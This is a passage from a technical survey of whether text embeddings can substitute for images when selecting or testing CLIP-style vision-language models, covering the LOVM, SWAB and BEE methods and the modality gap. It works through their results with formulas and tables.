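In *LOVM*, Zohar, Huang and colleagues (2023) built a benchmark for this task, which they call language-only vision model selection. Three of the four had also worked on DrML, and they cite its claim of cross-modal transfer as a reason to expect text to work. They measured the zero-shot accuracy of 35 models on 23 image datasets, including everyday objects, satellite images, retina scans and handwritten digits. A method receives the class names and a short description of a new task, and must rank the models and predict their accuracies.

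Their own method, which later work calls ModelGPT, has five steps:

1. Ask a language model (GPT-3.5) for 50 captions per class, and for synonyms of each class name, such as "seat" for "chair". The prompt requests "long and confusing" captions because ordinary ones varied too little.
2. Encode the class names as for a zero-shot classifier, which gives one vector $y^c$ per class, and encode the captions.
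3. Add random noise to the caption embeddings and assign each caption to the class whose vector is most similar. The share of correct answers is the text accuracy. An F1 score comes from the same predictions.
4. Compute four more scores, which describe how the text embeddings are arranged.
5. Fit a linear formula that predicts true accuracy from these scores, using the other datasets, and apply it to the new one.

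One of the four scores in step 4, the Fisher criterion, measures how close each class is to its nearest neighbour. With $C$ classes, it is

$$\frac{1}{C}\sum_{j=1}^{C}\max_{c\neq j}\cos(y^j,y^c)$$

A high value means the model gives some classes nearly the same vector, so it may confuse them. The silhouette score also measures how distinct the classes are, but it does so by comparing the captions of each class with those of the nearest other class. Class dispersion is the average similarity between captions and their own class vector. Synonym consistency is the average similarity between synonyms and the class name.

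The noise in step 3 is necessary because, without it, many models classify nearly every caption correctly, so the scores can't separate good models from bad ones. Text accuracy tracked true accuracy best at a noise level of 0.1 and less well at higher levels. Finding the right level required real images, though not necessarily images from the new task.

Zohar and colleagues grade the rankings by top-5 recall and Kendall's $\tau$. Top-5 recall is the share of the five best models that also appear in the predicted top five. Picking five of the 35 models at random would give 0.14 on average. Kendall's $\tau$ is the share of model pairs ranked in the right order minus the share ranked in the wrong order, so it runs from −1 to 1.

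Ranking the models by text accuracy and F1 gave a recall of 0.226, or about one correct model out of five. Ranking them by their accuracy on ImageNet photographs, whatever the new task was, gave 0.452. Adding the text scores to ImageNet accuracy raised recall to 0.461, or one more correct model across all 23 datasets. The comparison slightly favours ImageNet accuracy because ImageNet is one of the 23 datasets, but that doesn't explain a difference this large.

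### A larger test

In *Bridge the Modality and Capability Gaps in Vision-Language Model Selection*, Yi, He and colleagues (2024) extended the benchmark to 43 models and tested whether texts can stand in for images. They generated 50 texts for each of ImageNet's 1,000 classes, had every model classify them, and compared each model's accuracy on the texts with its accuracy on ImageNet photographs. The two accuracies matched poorly. Yi and colleagues concluded that the texts were ineffective substitutes for images, and blamed the modality gap.

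They also tried standard transferability scores, which estimate from a model's embeddings of a labelled dataset how well the model suits it. Such scores normally need images. Yi and colleagues computed them on the generated texts instead. The table shows the averages over the 23 datasets, along with the results of their own method, SWAB:

| Ranking based on | Top-5 recall | Kendall's τ |
|---|---|---|
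| H-Score on generated text | 0.174 | 0.000 |
| LogME on generated text | 0.191 | −0.014 |
| ModelGPT's text scores alone | 0.216 | 0.061 |
| The same scores after SWAB's gap correction | 0.371 | 0.080 |
| Accuracy on ImageNet photographs | 0.443 | 0.267 |
| ModelGPT (text scores and ImageNet accuracy) | 0.446 | 0.270 |
| SWAB, full system | 0.504 | 0.318 |

ModelGPT performs almost exactly as well as ImageNet accuracy alone, so its text scores added almost nothing. ImageNet accuracy isn't hard to beat either, because models' ranks vary widely between datasets. On average, a model's best and worst ranks were 39 places apart.

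The τ values near zero mean that text failed to find the best models, not that the whole ranking was random. This benchmark computes τ only over models that appear in both the predicted and the true top five, and sets it to zero when there is no pair to compare. H-Score's recall of 0.174 means that the two lists shared fewer than one model on average, so there was usually no pair. Zohar and colleagues' results by dataset show the same effect. The four scores from step 4 had an average τ of −0.014, which came from −0.33 on a flower dataset and zeros on the 22 others.

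In *Learning to Rank Pre-trained Vision-Language Models for Downstream Tasks*, Ding, Jiang and colleagues (2024) computed τ over all 31 CLIP models on ten datasets. Text accuracy and F1 reached 0.32, which means 66% of model pairs were in the right order. Three of the four other scores (all but synonym consistency) together reached 0.17. So text carries some information about which models are better. The results varied widely by dataset, with a τ of 0.53 for textures and 0.51 for guessing the country where a photo was taken, but 0.05 for pet breeds and −0.05 for house numbers.

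Ding and colleagues also tried using unlabelled images, which are often easy to get. Their method checks whether the classes are arranged alike in the text embeddings and the image embeddings. It reached a τ of 0.62, which means it put 81% of pairs of models in the right order. Even ranking models by their average confidence on the unlabelled images gave 0.55. The difference was smaller in practice. The model ranked first by text accuracy and F1 averaged 59% accuracy, compared with 62% for the one ranked first by Ding and colleagues' method and 66% for the best available model.

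### Borrowing the gap from similar classes

If the modality gap causes the mismatch, correcting for it should help. Computing the gap normally requires images of the new classes, which the user doesn't have. SWAB instead estimates it from similar classes in other datasets. For example, if the new task includes "gull" and another dataset has photographs of terns, the gap for terns may be a reasonable guess for gulls.

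SWAB first measures the gap for every class $k$ that has images. The gap vector $g_k$ is the average image embedding of the class minus the embedding of its name. To decide how much each known class should contribute to each new one, SWAB compares the class names, using a separate language model, and solves an optimal transport problem. One can picture the known classes as warehouses with equal stock and the new classes as shops with equal demand. Shipping is cheap between classes with similar names, and the task is to find the cheapest plan that meets all the demand. With $K$ known classes and $J$ new ones, the plan $\gamma$ solves

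$$\min_{\gamma\geq 0}\ \sum_{k,j}\gamma_{kj}\,\mathrm{cost}_{kj}\quad\text{with}\quad \sum_j\gamma_{kj}=\frac{1}{K},\quad \sum_k\gamma_{kj}=\frac{1}{J}$$

The estimated gap for a new class $j$ is a weighted average of the known gaps:

$$\hat g_j = J\sum_{k}\gamma_{kj}\,g_k$$

Optimal transport has to move all the mass from every known class, so even unrelated classes would contribute to $\hat g_j$. SWAB therefore drops known classes whose names don't resemble any of the new ones. It then adds $\hat g_j$ to the embedding of every generated text about class $j$ and recomputes ModelGPT's scores.

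With text scores alone, the correction raised top-5 recall from 0.216 to 0.371, or from about 1.1 to 1.9 correct models out of five. Kendall's τ rose only slightly, from 0.061 to 0.080. The corrected scores were still worse than ImageNet accuracy.

The full SWAB system reached a τ of 0.318, against 0.267 for ImageNet accuracy, but it uses more than corrected text. It also includes each model's ImageNet accuracy, and it averages the resulting ranking with a second one, based on how well the models did on real photographs of related classes. The second ranking alone had a recall of 0.513, slightly above the full system's 0.504, though its τ was only 0.217. Much of SWAB's success therefore comes from finding relevant images.

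Even the gap correction brings in information from photographs. Adding $g_k$ to the embedding of a class name gives the average embedding of that class's photographs. SWAB's correction therefore moves texts about gulls towards photographs of similar birds, and texts about trucks towards photographs of similar vehicles. As a result, we can't tell from the improvement how much of the original problem was due to the gap and how much to missing knowledge about images.

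Yi and colleagues compared class-level gaps with a single average gap for the whole dataset. On ImageNet, individual gap vectors had an average cosine similarity of 0.68 with the dataset's average gap and 0.85 with the average for their own class. Class-level gaps also gave better rankings, with a recall of 0.474 against 0.443 when ImageNet accuracy was included. These figures are evidence against a strictly constant gap, but the gap probably varies less than they suggest. Yi and colleagues subtracted the embedding of a bare class name from each photograph's embedding, so a forest behind the gull counts as part of the gap, even though a fuller sentence could have mentioned it.

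### How a text probe differs

The text accuracy in these studies comes from comparing captions with class names. Both are text, so the image encoder isn't used. A model with a good text encoder and a bad image encoder would get a high score and still fail on photographs. Adding noise makes the captions harder to classify, but it can't show how good the image encoder is.

A text probe goes through a head trained on photographs, so the result depends partly on the image encoder. If the head relies on water to recognise waterbirds, passing a sentence through it can reveal this, but comparing the sentence with the word "waterbird" would not. Zhang and colleagues' ImageNet experiment shows how different the two tests are. The head trained on photographs made far more mistakes on sentences than the head trained on sentences, which classified them almost perfectly. Scores close to this ceiling are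 what made it necessary to add noise in LOVM.

The poor results in model selection therefore don't show that text probes fail, but they do point to a weakness that probes share. A probe never passes through the image encoder, so it can expose a bad rule in the head much more easily than a defect in the encoder. Suppose the encoder gives photographs of gulls in fog much the same embeddings as photographs of empty beaches. The head will misclassify those gulls, but the text embedding of "a photo of a gull in fog" may still clearly represent a gull.

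### Ranking models and ranking contexts

Model selection also requires a different kind of comparison from testing a single classifier. Each of the 43 models has its own encoders and modality gap, so text-based estimates may be ten points too high for one model and five too low for another, and these errors need not cancel. A tester with a single classifier mostly wants to compare contexts, such as waterbirds on the ocean and waterbirds in a forest. Both descriptions go through the same text encoder and head, and an error that affects both equally doesn't change the comparison.

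To see when the errors cancel, take a linear head with two classes and write $s(u)=w\cdot u+b$ for the score of "waterbird" minus the score of "landbird". For waterbirds in context $a$, let $x_a$ be the average image embedding, $y_a$ the text embedding and $g_a=x_a-y_a$ the gap between them. Then, for two contexts $a$ and $a'$,

$$s(x_a)-s(x_{a'}) = s(y_a)-s(y_{a'}) + w\cdot(g_a-g_{a'})$$

If the gap is the same in both contexts, the last term is zero, and the difference between the sentences equals the difference between the photographs. The order of the contexts within the class is then right even if the gap is large, differs between waterbirds and landbirds, and the head is sensitive to it.

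For example, suppose a classifier gives photographs of waterbirds an average score of 1.5 on the ocean, 0.6 on a lake and −0.5 in a forest, and the gap lowers the score of every sentence about waterbirds by 1. The sentences then score 0.5, −0.4 and −1.5. A tester would wrongly report that the classifier fails on lakes, but would correctly rank forests as the worst context. If the gap lowered the scores of sentences about lakes by 2.5 instead of 1, they would score −1.9, and the tester would wrongly rank lakes as the worst.

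This also shows why SWAB's class-level correction wouldn't help a tester rank contexts within a class. It adds the same vector to every sentence about waterbirds, so all their scores move together. It could help compare classes, such as whether waterbirds on land are a bigger problem than landbirds on water, because the two classes' gaps may differ.

Several parts of the objection survive this distinction:

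- Even if a sentence got the average score for its context right, it wouldn't give the error rate. That also depends on how widely the photographs vary around the average, and one sentence can't show that.
- Comparing two classifiers built on different encoders is a model-ranking problem. If text probes suggest that one of them depends less on backgrounds, the difference could come from their gaps.
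- The order of contexts is only reliable if the gap changes little from one context to another, compared with the differences between the text scores. The model-selection studies didn't measure this, since their texts were grouped by class.

### Text scores within a single model

There is some evidence that text can rank tasks or classes for a single model. In an early example from medical imaging, *Towards Reliable Zero Shot Classification in Self-Supervised Models with Conformal Prediction* (2022) measured how far the text embedding of each diagnosis lay from its 500 nearest training captions. Diagnoses further from the captions tended to have worse zero-shot results. Edema (excess fluid) was the closest and the most accurate, while consolidation (fluid or other material filling the air spaces of the lung) was the furthest and the least accurate. This evidence is weak because it covers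 only a handful of diagnoses.

LOVM contains a larger test of this kind, because methods also had to predict accuracies. Predictions from the four scores in step 4 were off by 14 percentage points on average, compared with 22 when each model was assumed to do as well as it did on ImageNet. The predictions explained about 55% of the variation in true accuracy, which Zohar and colleagues attribute mainly to a rough estimate of each dataset's difficulty. Text was therefore more useful for distinguishing hard tasks from easy ones than good models from bad ones. But the tasks ranged from two classes to 1,000, and from pets to retina scans, so they differed far more than two backgrounds for the same bird. Some predictions were also badly wrong. Even with ImageNet accuracy added, predicted accuracy was off by 44 points on the task of identifying the country where a photograph was taken.

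Newer work is more optimistic about predictions within a model. A George Washington University thesis, *Will CLIP Zero-Shot, Using Text to Predict Zero-Shot Image Classification*, concludes that text embeddings alone can effectively predict CLIP's zero-shot accuracy, which varies from class to class. *Will It Zero-Shot?* (Robbins, Liu and colleagues, 2026) also starts from text-only scores, but then generates synthetic images of the classes and tests the model on them, which it reports improves the predictions substantially. Generated images go through the image encoder, so they can reveal problems that text embeddings miss, and users can check that the images show the intended class.

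A harder case is two sets of images that people would describe in the same words. ImageNet-v2 is a newer test set with the same 1,000 classes as ImageNet, collected in much the same way. The CLIP model that Zohar and colleagues used scored 76.2% on the original and 70.1% on the new version. The same sentences describe both sets, so any text-only method must predict the same accuracy for both. Zohar and colleagues then tried to rank ImageNet and four variants, including sketches and artistic renditions, by difficulty. Their best text measure put six of the ten pairs in the right order, barely better than chance. Five measures based on small samples of unlabelled images did even worse.

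### How many photographs a class name is worth

*Text Is Just Another Shot in Vision-Language Models* (2026) offers a way to put a number on how good a substitute text is. It treats a class name as one more noisy observation of the class. Photographs of gulls scatter around an average image embedding with variance $\sigma^2$, and the embedding of "a photo of a gull" misses that average by an error with variance $\tau^2$ (unrelated to Kendall's τ). Given $n$ photographs with average $\bar x$ and the text embedding $t$, the best estimate of the class average is

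$$\frac{n\,\bar x+\kappa\,t}{n+\kappa},\qquad \kappa=\frac{\sigma^2}{\tau^2}$$

The text counts as much as $\kappa$ images. For CLIP, $\kappa$ is about 4, because a zero-shot classifier is about as accurate as a head trained on four labelled images per class. The text therefore gets all the weight when there are no images, half when there are four, and a tenth when there are 36.

On this account, text is most useful where a tester has no images. It also becomes less useful as image encoders improve, because $\kappa$ falls when photographs of the same class cluster more tightly while the text stays equally far from them. However, the figure of four applies to class names used to build a classifier. A description of a rare context could be worth more or less than that, depending on how closely its embedding matches photographs of that context.

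## The view that text should be used to read the classifier's weights

A tester can compare a linear head's weights with the text embeddings of single words instead of giving the head sentences to classify. If the weights for "waterbird" are much closer to the embedding of "boat" than the weights for "landbird" are, the head has probably learned to associate boats with waterbirds. The tester can detect this even if no test image shows a landbird near a boat.

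Păduraru, Bărbălau and colleagues (2024) turned this idea into *WASP*, a method for finding spurious correlations. They renamed it BEE in a 2026 revision. They point out that methods based on errors find a correlation only if some validation image contradicts it. Methods that count which things occur together in the training data may report correlations that the classifier never learned. DrML, the method of Zhang and colleagues, needs a person to list the combinations worth testing. BEE collects its candidates automatically and evaluates them using the trained weights.

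### How BEE finds suspicious concepts

Write $M(\cdot)$ for the embedding of an image or a phrase. BEE works as follows:

1. Set the initial weight vector of each class to the embedding of its name, $w_k^0 = M(\text{name}_k)$. Before training, the head is therefore a zero-shot classifier.
2. Train the head on labelled images, rescaling each weight vector to length one after every update. The weights drift away from the class names towards whatever separates the classes in these images.
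3. Caption the images with a captioning model and extract the most prominent phrases from the captions.
4. Remove the classes from the phrases. A language model shortens "bird sitting on a boat" to "boat". WordNet, a dictionary that arranges words from general to specific, then catches leftover words for kinds of bird, or for broader categories that include birds.
5. Score the remaining phrases, which Păduraru and colleagues call class-neutral concepts, and keep the highest-scoring ones for each class.

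The positive score measures how strongly a concept $c$ speaks for class $k$. With $t = M(c)$, it is

$$s_k^+(c) = w_k\cdot t-\min_j\, w_j\cdot t$$

Subtracting the lowest value over all classes gives a low score to a phrase that resembles every class equally. The negative score uses the dissimilarity $-w_k\cdot t$ instead. In a proof in their appendix, Păduraru and colleagues write it as

$$s_k^-(c) = -w_k\cdot t-\min_j\,(-w_j\cdot t) = \max_j\, w_j\cdot t-w_k\cdot t$$

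With two classes, the positive score for one equals the negative score for the other, so "forest" counts for "landbird" as much as it counts against "waterbird".

To decide how many concepts to keep, BEE sorts the scores from high to low, drops the zeros and smooths the rest with a moving average over $r$ neighbours. It then draws a straight line from the first smoothed score to the last. The scores usually fall steeply and then level off, so their curve sags below the line, and BEE cuts the list where it sags most. For smoothed scores $\bar s_1,\dots,\bar s_p$, the number of concepts kept is

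$$m=\lfloor r/2\rfloor+\arg\max_i\left(\bar s_1-i\,\frac{\bar s_1-\bar s_p}{p-1}-\bar s_i\right)$$

On Waterbirds, 294 candidates passed the filter, and BEE kept 22 for "landbird" and 21 for "waterbird". The landbird list starts with "forest floor" and includes several phrases about bamboo. The waterbird list starts with "swimming in the water" and includes "boat" and "lifeguard". A test based only on the four official backgrounds would not have included "lifeguard".

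### The same number as a text probe

For a linear head with no offset, the product $w_k\cdot t$ is exactly the score that the head would give class $k$ if the phrase were fed in as a text probe. For example, "forest floor" has a score of 0.056 for "landbird". The head divides its scores by CLIP's temperature of 1/100, so the difference between the two classes becomes 5.6. The head would therefore classify "forest floor" as a landbird with a probability of over 99%, although the phrase mentions no bird.

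So BEE still uses text embeddings and is still subject to the modality gap, but it uses the score differently from DrML. A DrML sentence names a bird and a place, and the tester checks whether the correct class scores highest, and by how much. A BEE phrase has no correct class, so the tester only checks whether it ranks above other phrases.

A constant gap $g$ subtracts the same amount, $w_k\cdot g$, from every phrase's score for class $k$. DrML compares classes, so it requires that amount to be the same for every class. But the gap can't change the order of phrases ranked for a single class, whether by $w_k\cdot t$ or by the dissimilarity $-w_k\cdot t$, no matter how large the gap is or how sensitive the head is to it.

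The positive score is less safe from the gap because it uses a minimum. If class $j$ scores lowest for a phrase both with and without the gap, the gap changes the phrase's score by $(w_j-w_k)\cdot g$. With two classes, $j$ is always the other class unless the score is zero. The order of the nonzero scores therefore stays the same, but phrases near zero can move from one class's list to the other's. A constant gap could also make all the scores on one list larger. The top waterbird scores are about twice the top landbird scores, so the lists alone don't show whether water has the stronger influence.

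With more classes, the order itself can change, even if every phrase keeps the same lowest class. In this invented example, the gap raises the scores for "peafowl" by 0.08 and leaves the others alone:

| Phrase | Fire truck | Peafowl | Lobster | Positive score for fire truck |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firefighter, no gap | 0.30 | 0.00 | 0.10 | 0.30 |
| Hydrant, no gap | 0.30 | 0.15 | 0.05 | 0.25 |
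| Firefighter, with gap | 0.30 | 0.08 | 0.10 | 0.22 |
| Hydrant, with gap | 0.30 | 0.23 | 0.05 | 0.25 |

"Peafowl" remains the lowest class for "firefighter" and "lobster" for "hydrant", but the two phrases swap places. The negative score in the appendix has the same weakness, with the highest class instead of the lowest. Subtracting the average over all classes rather than the minimum would fix this, because the gap would then add the same amount to every phrase.

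All this assumes a constant gap. If the gap differs between "firefighter" and "hydrant", the ranking can be wrong whichever formula the tester uses.

### Peafowl and firemen

The most striking evidence for BEE comes from ImageNet, where Păduraru and colleagues trained a head on CLIP embeddings and scored 368,170 candidate phrases. The top phrases for "fire truck" were about firefighters, who are not an ImageNet class. To check whether firefighters alone could trigger the prediction, they generated 1,000 images from the prompt "a photo of a peafowl" and 1,000 from "firemen and a peafowl", and checked by hand that the images matched the prompts. They did the same for two other concepts:

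| Animal in the image | Added concept | Recognised without it | Recognised with it | Wrong class that BEE pointed to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peafowl | Firemen | 100% | 5.3% | Fire truck, 93.4% |
| Mexican hairless dog | Man reading a newspaper | 47.5% | 0.9% | Crossword, 36.6% |
| Bernese mountain dog | Shrimp and pasta | 99.8% | 10.6% | American lobster, 37.2% |

The images contained none of the wrong classes in the last column. The peafowl result is hard to explain as general confusion over a crowded picture, because nearly every error was the one class identified from the weights. The evidence is weaker for the Bernese mountain dog, where fewer than half the errors were lobsters. ImageNet also has classes for plates and carbonara, so some of the other errors may be correct labels for other things in the picture.

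Păduraru and colleagues also tried a second image generator, with 20 images of a peafowl alone and 20 of a peafowl with a firefighter. Accuracy fell from 100% to 50%, and every wrong prediction was "fire truck". They report the same pattern in news photographs they found by hand, but give no count.

These experiments show that some of BEE's top concepts matter a great deal, but they don't show how many do. Păduraru and colleagues chose three concepts from a very long list and did not add low-scoring concepts, such as nurses, to the same scenes for comparison. Testing a random sample of high-ranked and low-ranked concepts would better show how often the ranking is right.

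They also ran dozens of other ImageNet classifiers on the same images to see whether the correlation came from CLIP or from ImageNet. With firemen in the picture, AlexNet, an early network, recognised only 4.6% of the peafowl. A ResNet-50 recognised 30.1%, but the same architecture with weights from a later release recognised 80.1%, and one large vision transformer recognised 99.7%. All of them recognised essentially every peafowl when there were no firemen. Păduraru and colleagues conclude that the correlation comes mostly from the dataset, and the failures of networks unrelated to CLIP support this. The wide range also shows that a correlation in the data need not have much effect on a given classifier, which is a good reason to read that classifier's weights instead of just counting what its training images contain.

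### Using the concepts on Waterbirds

On Waterbirds, Păduraru and colleagues tested the concepts by adding them to the prompts of a zero-shot classifier, replacing "a photo of a waterbird" with prompts such as "a photo of a waterbird in the forest". When they used the concepts from both lists for both classes, worst-group accuracy rose from 35.2% to 50.3%, and average accuracy from 84.2% to 86.3%. But when each class got only its own positive concepts, so that the waterbird prompts all described watery scenes, worst-group accuracy fell to 16.7%.

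The cut-off rule also helped, since keeping the top 30 candidates instead gave 46.3%. Păduraru and colleagues tried correcting for the modality gap by subtracting half of it and rescaling the embeddings, but worst-group accuracy was 48.7%, slightly below the 50.3% without a correction. This fits the argument that a constant gap matters little for ranking with two classes, but the evidence is indirect because the prompts can work equally well with a somewhat different list.

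This experiment provides little evidence about the trained head, because the improved classifier is a different one, built entirely from text. It mainly shows that BEE's list describes the backgrounds in the dataset. Someone who knew about these backgrounds could have written similar prompts.

Another experiment tests the connection to photographs more directly. Păduraru and colleagues removed every waterbird on land and every landbird on water from the training data, so that no training image contradicted the spurious correlation. They then trained heads with an extra penalty. For each selected concept, it pushed the products $w_k\cdot t$ for all classes towards their average, so that the concept would no longer favour any class. The table shows accuracy on real test images from the worst group:

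| Training | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|
| No penalty | 43.2% |
| Penalty on random class-neutral concepts | 46.6% |
| Penalty on concepts from a method that analyses the training data | 50.4% |
| Penalty on BEE's concepts | 57.9% |

The penalty contains only text embeddings, but it changed how the head classified photographs, so the products $w_k\cdot t$ must reflect something about the head's response to images. The comparison with random concepts also shows that the ranking is informative. But the penalty did not clearly help on CelebA, where the task was to recognise blond hair. Worst-group accuracy rose only from 9.6% to 10.4%, which is within the variation between training runs.

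### What starting from class names does to the scores

Step 1 of BEE complicates the reading of the weights. In plain gradient descent, every update adds multiples of image embeddings to a weight vector. Ignoring the rescaling, the trained weights are therefore

$$w_k = M(\text{name}_k)+\sum_i a_{ik}\,x_i$$

where the numbers $a_{ik}$ are positive for images of class $k$ and negative for the others. A concept with text embedding $t$ then gets

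$$w_k\cdot t = M(\text{name}_k)\cdot t+\sum_i a_{ik}\,(x_i\cdot t)$$

The sum consists of similarities between images and text, which is what CLIP's training controls. The first term compares the class name with the concept, and it was there before the head had seen a single photograph. (Păduraru and colleagues used the AdamW optimizer, which scales each coordinate separately, so the equation only holds roughly for their heads.)

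The twelve highest-scoring concepts for "waterbird" all contain "water", which resembles the class name as a word. How much of their scores comes from the photographs and how much from the name can't be determined from the scores alone. Training doesn't necessarily remove the name's influence. In directions where photographs hardly vary, the updates do little to separate the classes, so any difference between the two class names remains. That difference has almost no effect on photographs, but it can still affect the scores of phrases.

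The same ambiguity appears in the ImageNet lists. For "bald eagle", the top concept is "osprey flying", followed closely by phrases about American flags. The flags look like a spurious correlation, but an osprey is a similar bird. The filter doesn't remove it because WordNet places it beside the bald eagle rather than above or below it. For "eraser", the list starts with crayons and chalk, which could appear next to erasers in photographs or could just be words with related meanings.

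A simple control is to compute $(w_k-w_k^0)\cdot t$, which uses only the change in weights from training. Alternatively, the developer can start training from zero weights. Neither the scores nor the cut-off requires the head to start from text embeddings, so a tester can apply them to a head that somebody else trained on CLIP embeddings.

### Where BEE still needs images

BEE needs no photographs that contradict a correlation, but it does need labelled images to train the head and captions of those images to supply the concepts. The captions help by limiting the search to things that appear in the data. They also limit what BEE can find, as Păduraru and colleagues acknowledge, because a captioning model leaves out many details. Some correlations, especially those involving pixel-level detail, may also disappear in CLIP's embedding space.

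Computing the scores takes no images if the classifier head is already trained and a word list is available. A high score is a reason for suspicion, but it doesn't show that photographs with the concept will be misclassified, or how often. To find that out, Păduraru and colleagues had to generate and check thousands of images.

### Naming other weights with text

*From Weights to Concepts* (Gentile, Dall'Asen and colleagues, 2026) uses text to interpret the weights of CLIP's image encoder rather than those of a classifier head. The method, SITH, examines attention heads, which collect information from different parts of an image. Each head has a matrix that determines what information it passes on. SITH splits this matrix into directions with a singular value decomposition, then describes each direction with a few phrases from a large dictionary. For example, it describes one direction with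 "ocean beach", "surf culture" and "catalina island".

Gentile and colleagues found that a list of the phrases nearest to a direction covers only a narrow part of its meaning. If a direction stands for a red apple, the nearest phrase may be "red" or "apple", and either would be incomplete. SITH therefore picks phrases one at a time. After each pick, it subtracts the part of the direction that the chosen phrases explain, then looks for another phrase that fits the remainder and is related to those already chosen. BEE scores each phrase separately, so it could benefit from a similar step.

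Gentile and colleagues tested the descriptions by switching off the directions that a language model had linked to backgrounds. This raised the worst-group accuracy of a zero-shot classifier on Waterbirds from 47.9% to 70.6%, while switching off the same number of random directions lowered it to 45.1%. This result is stronger evidence than a plausible description, because the change affected how the encoder processed real photographs. It also means text can help with problems inside the image encoder, which text probes bypass. Gentile and colleagues call SITH data-free, but they reduce the modality gap by mean centring, which uses an average computed from a large set of images.

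Willi, Mathys and Graber (2026), in *Synthetic Image Detection with CLIP*, studied linear classifiers that tell photographs from AI-generated images. They describe the classifiers with 168 cues, each the difference between two text embeddings, such as "sharp detail" minus "blurry detail". Taking differences deals with a constant gap, because any offset shared by all texts cancels.

They also measured how much of the useful information such descriptions can capture. They used AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen generated image gets a higher score than a randomly chosen photograph. A classifier on the encoder's features just before the joint space scored 0.921, one on the joint embeddings scored 0.893, and one that received only the 168 cue scores reached 0.834. So even a long list of well-chosen words can miss some of the information a classifier could use. Some of that information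 never reaches the joint space, so text embeddings can't describe it.

Their work also points to a problem with the product $w\cdot t$. Willi and colleagues warn that comparing directions by plain cosine similarity can mislead when images vary much more in some directions than in others. They take this variation into account when they compare two classifiers, and the same reasoning applies to a classifier and a phrase. If $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix of the image embeddings, then the covariance between the head's score and an image's similarity to the phrase is

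$$w\cdot\Sigma t$$

A phrase can have a large $w\cdot t$ because of a direction in which real images barely differ. The large value then has little relation to the head's predictions. A tester can correct for this with unlabelled images, but not with text alone.

A classifier's weights can closely match a word that doesn't describe anything visible. Willi and colleagues describe earlier work in which Tatiana Gaintseva and colleagues compared the weights of similar detectors with text embeddings. Words such as "deeplearning" and "generative" were associated with images from GANs, an older type of image generator, probably because such words appeared in the captions of GAN images in CLIP's training data.

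## Is the gap a constant offset that can be removed?

Sentences can replace photographs most easily if the gap between a photograph and its caption is the same vector for every pair. A tester could then subtract that vector, or use a classifier head that ignores it, and each sentence would get the same score as its photograph. In CLIP, roughly half of a typical pair's gap, measured by squared length, is common to all pairs, and the rest varies from pair to pair. The optimistic and opposing views differ mainly about the part that varies. If it is random, it averages out over many sentences, but if it depends on what the picture shows, it can hide the failures a tester is looking for.

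### What centring leaves behind

Write $\bar g = \bar x - \bar y$ for the average gap. The residual $r$ of a pair is the rest of its gap, so the text embedding is

$$y = x - \bar g - r$$

A linear head gives this embedding the score

$$w_c\cdot y + b_c = (w_c\cdot x + b_c) - w_c\cdot\bar g - w_c\cdot r$$

Mean centring cancels the term with $\bar g$, which is also zero when the average gap doesn't affect the head's output, as in the theorem behind DrML. Either way, the sentence's score differs from the photograph's by exactly $-w_c\cdot r$. Across all classes, the error is $-Wr$, the head's weights applied to the residual.

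Residuals average to zero over all pairs by definition, but they may not within a group such as waterbirds in forests. If a group's average residual is $\bar r_a$, sentences about that group give an average error of $-W\bar r_a$. Rewording the sentences reduces the random error but not this average.

In the earlier bird example, the head gave a waterbird in a forest a score of −0.25 and called it a landbird. Suppose the text encoder understates the background, so that the sentence has −0.2 for it instead of −0.5. With the same weights, the sentence scores

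$$1\times 0.5 + 1.5\times(-0.2) = 0.2$$

The head classifies the sentence correctly, and the tester misses a real failure.

Centring may not help here. If sentences understate water as much as they understate land, the two kinds of residual point in opposite directions and cancel in the average. The sentence about a landbird on water would score −0.2 where its photograph scores 0.25, so the sentences would miss the second failure too. They would still rank the contexts correctly, with 0.8 for a waterbird on water and 0.2 for one in a forest. Understated backgrounds are therefore a bigger problem for testing whether the head fails than for finding where it is weakest.

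### How large the residual is

Zhang and colleagues measured the gap for CLIP on the captioned photographs of MS-COCO. The gap of a single pair had an average length of 1.18, and its average cosine similarity with the average gap was 0.70. The part along the average gap is therefore about $1.18\times 0.70 \approx 0.83$ long, and by Pythagoras the part at right angles to it is about

$$\sqrt{1.18^2-0.83^2}\approx 0.84$$

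The first number agrees well with the 0.82 that Liang and colleagues found for the distance between the two averages. The same calculation for Zhang and colleagues' other measurements gives the last two columns of this table:

| Model and data | Length of gap | Cosine with average gap | Shared part | Residual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, MS-COCO, single pairs | 1.18 | 0.70 | 0.83 | 0.84 |
| CLIP, MS-COCO, class averages | 0.88 | 0.94 | 0.83 | 0.30 |
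| CLIP, ImageNet, class averages | 1.00 | 0.83 | 0.83 | 0.56 |
| ConVIRT (medical images), single pairs | 1.22 | 0.67 | 0.82 | 0.91 |
| VideoCLIP (videos), single pairs | 1.35 | 0.79 | 1.07 | 0.83 |
| CLASP (proteins), single pairs | 1.33 | 0.79 | 1.05 | 0.82 |

The medical model has the largest residual, and there it exceeds the shared part.

With a residual of 0.84, a caption tends to lie further from its own photograph, even after centring, than that photograph lies from the average of all photographs. Liang and colleagues found an average cosine similarity of 0.47 between CLIP's embeddings of different photographs, which puts a typical photograph about $\sqrt{1-0.47}\approx 0.73$ from that average.

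Heads can transfer despite the residual because only its component along the head's weights matters. If a residual of length 0.84 points in a random direction in 512 dimensions, its component along a unit weight vector is typically $0.84/\sqrt{512}$, or about 0.04. If the residual lines up with the weights, the component can be as large as 0.84, about twenty times as much. The residual's length is therefore a poor predictor of its effect on a particular head unless its direction is known to be roughly random.

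Zhang and colleagues describe the gap as approximately constant, particularly at the class level, and cite the cosine of 0.94. But averaging overstates how constant the gap is. *Connect, Collapse, Corrupt*, their follow-up, sorts the MS-COCO pairs at random into groups of 100 and reports that each group's average gap has a cosine of 0.99 with the overall average. Averaging 100 random residuals shrinks them tenfold, from 0.84 to 0.084, and next to a shared part of 0.83 this is enough to give a cosine of 0.99. The measurement therefore cannot show whether the gap is constant across single pairs.

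The class averages are more informative, and they are evidence that the residuals are not purely random. Random residuals of length 0.84 would have an average of length 0.30 in a class of only eight pairs, and most of the 80 object classes in MS-COCO appear in far more images than that. Part of the residual must therefore depend on the class. The ImageNet figure is larger still, at 0.56, presumably because its texts are only class names in templates, which omit everything else in the photograph.

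A residual shared by a whole class does not affect the order of contexts within that class. A tester comparing backgrounds needs to know how the residual varies between backgrounds, and none of these measurements groups the pairs by background.

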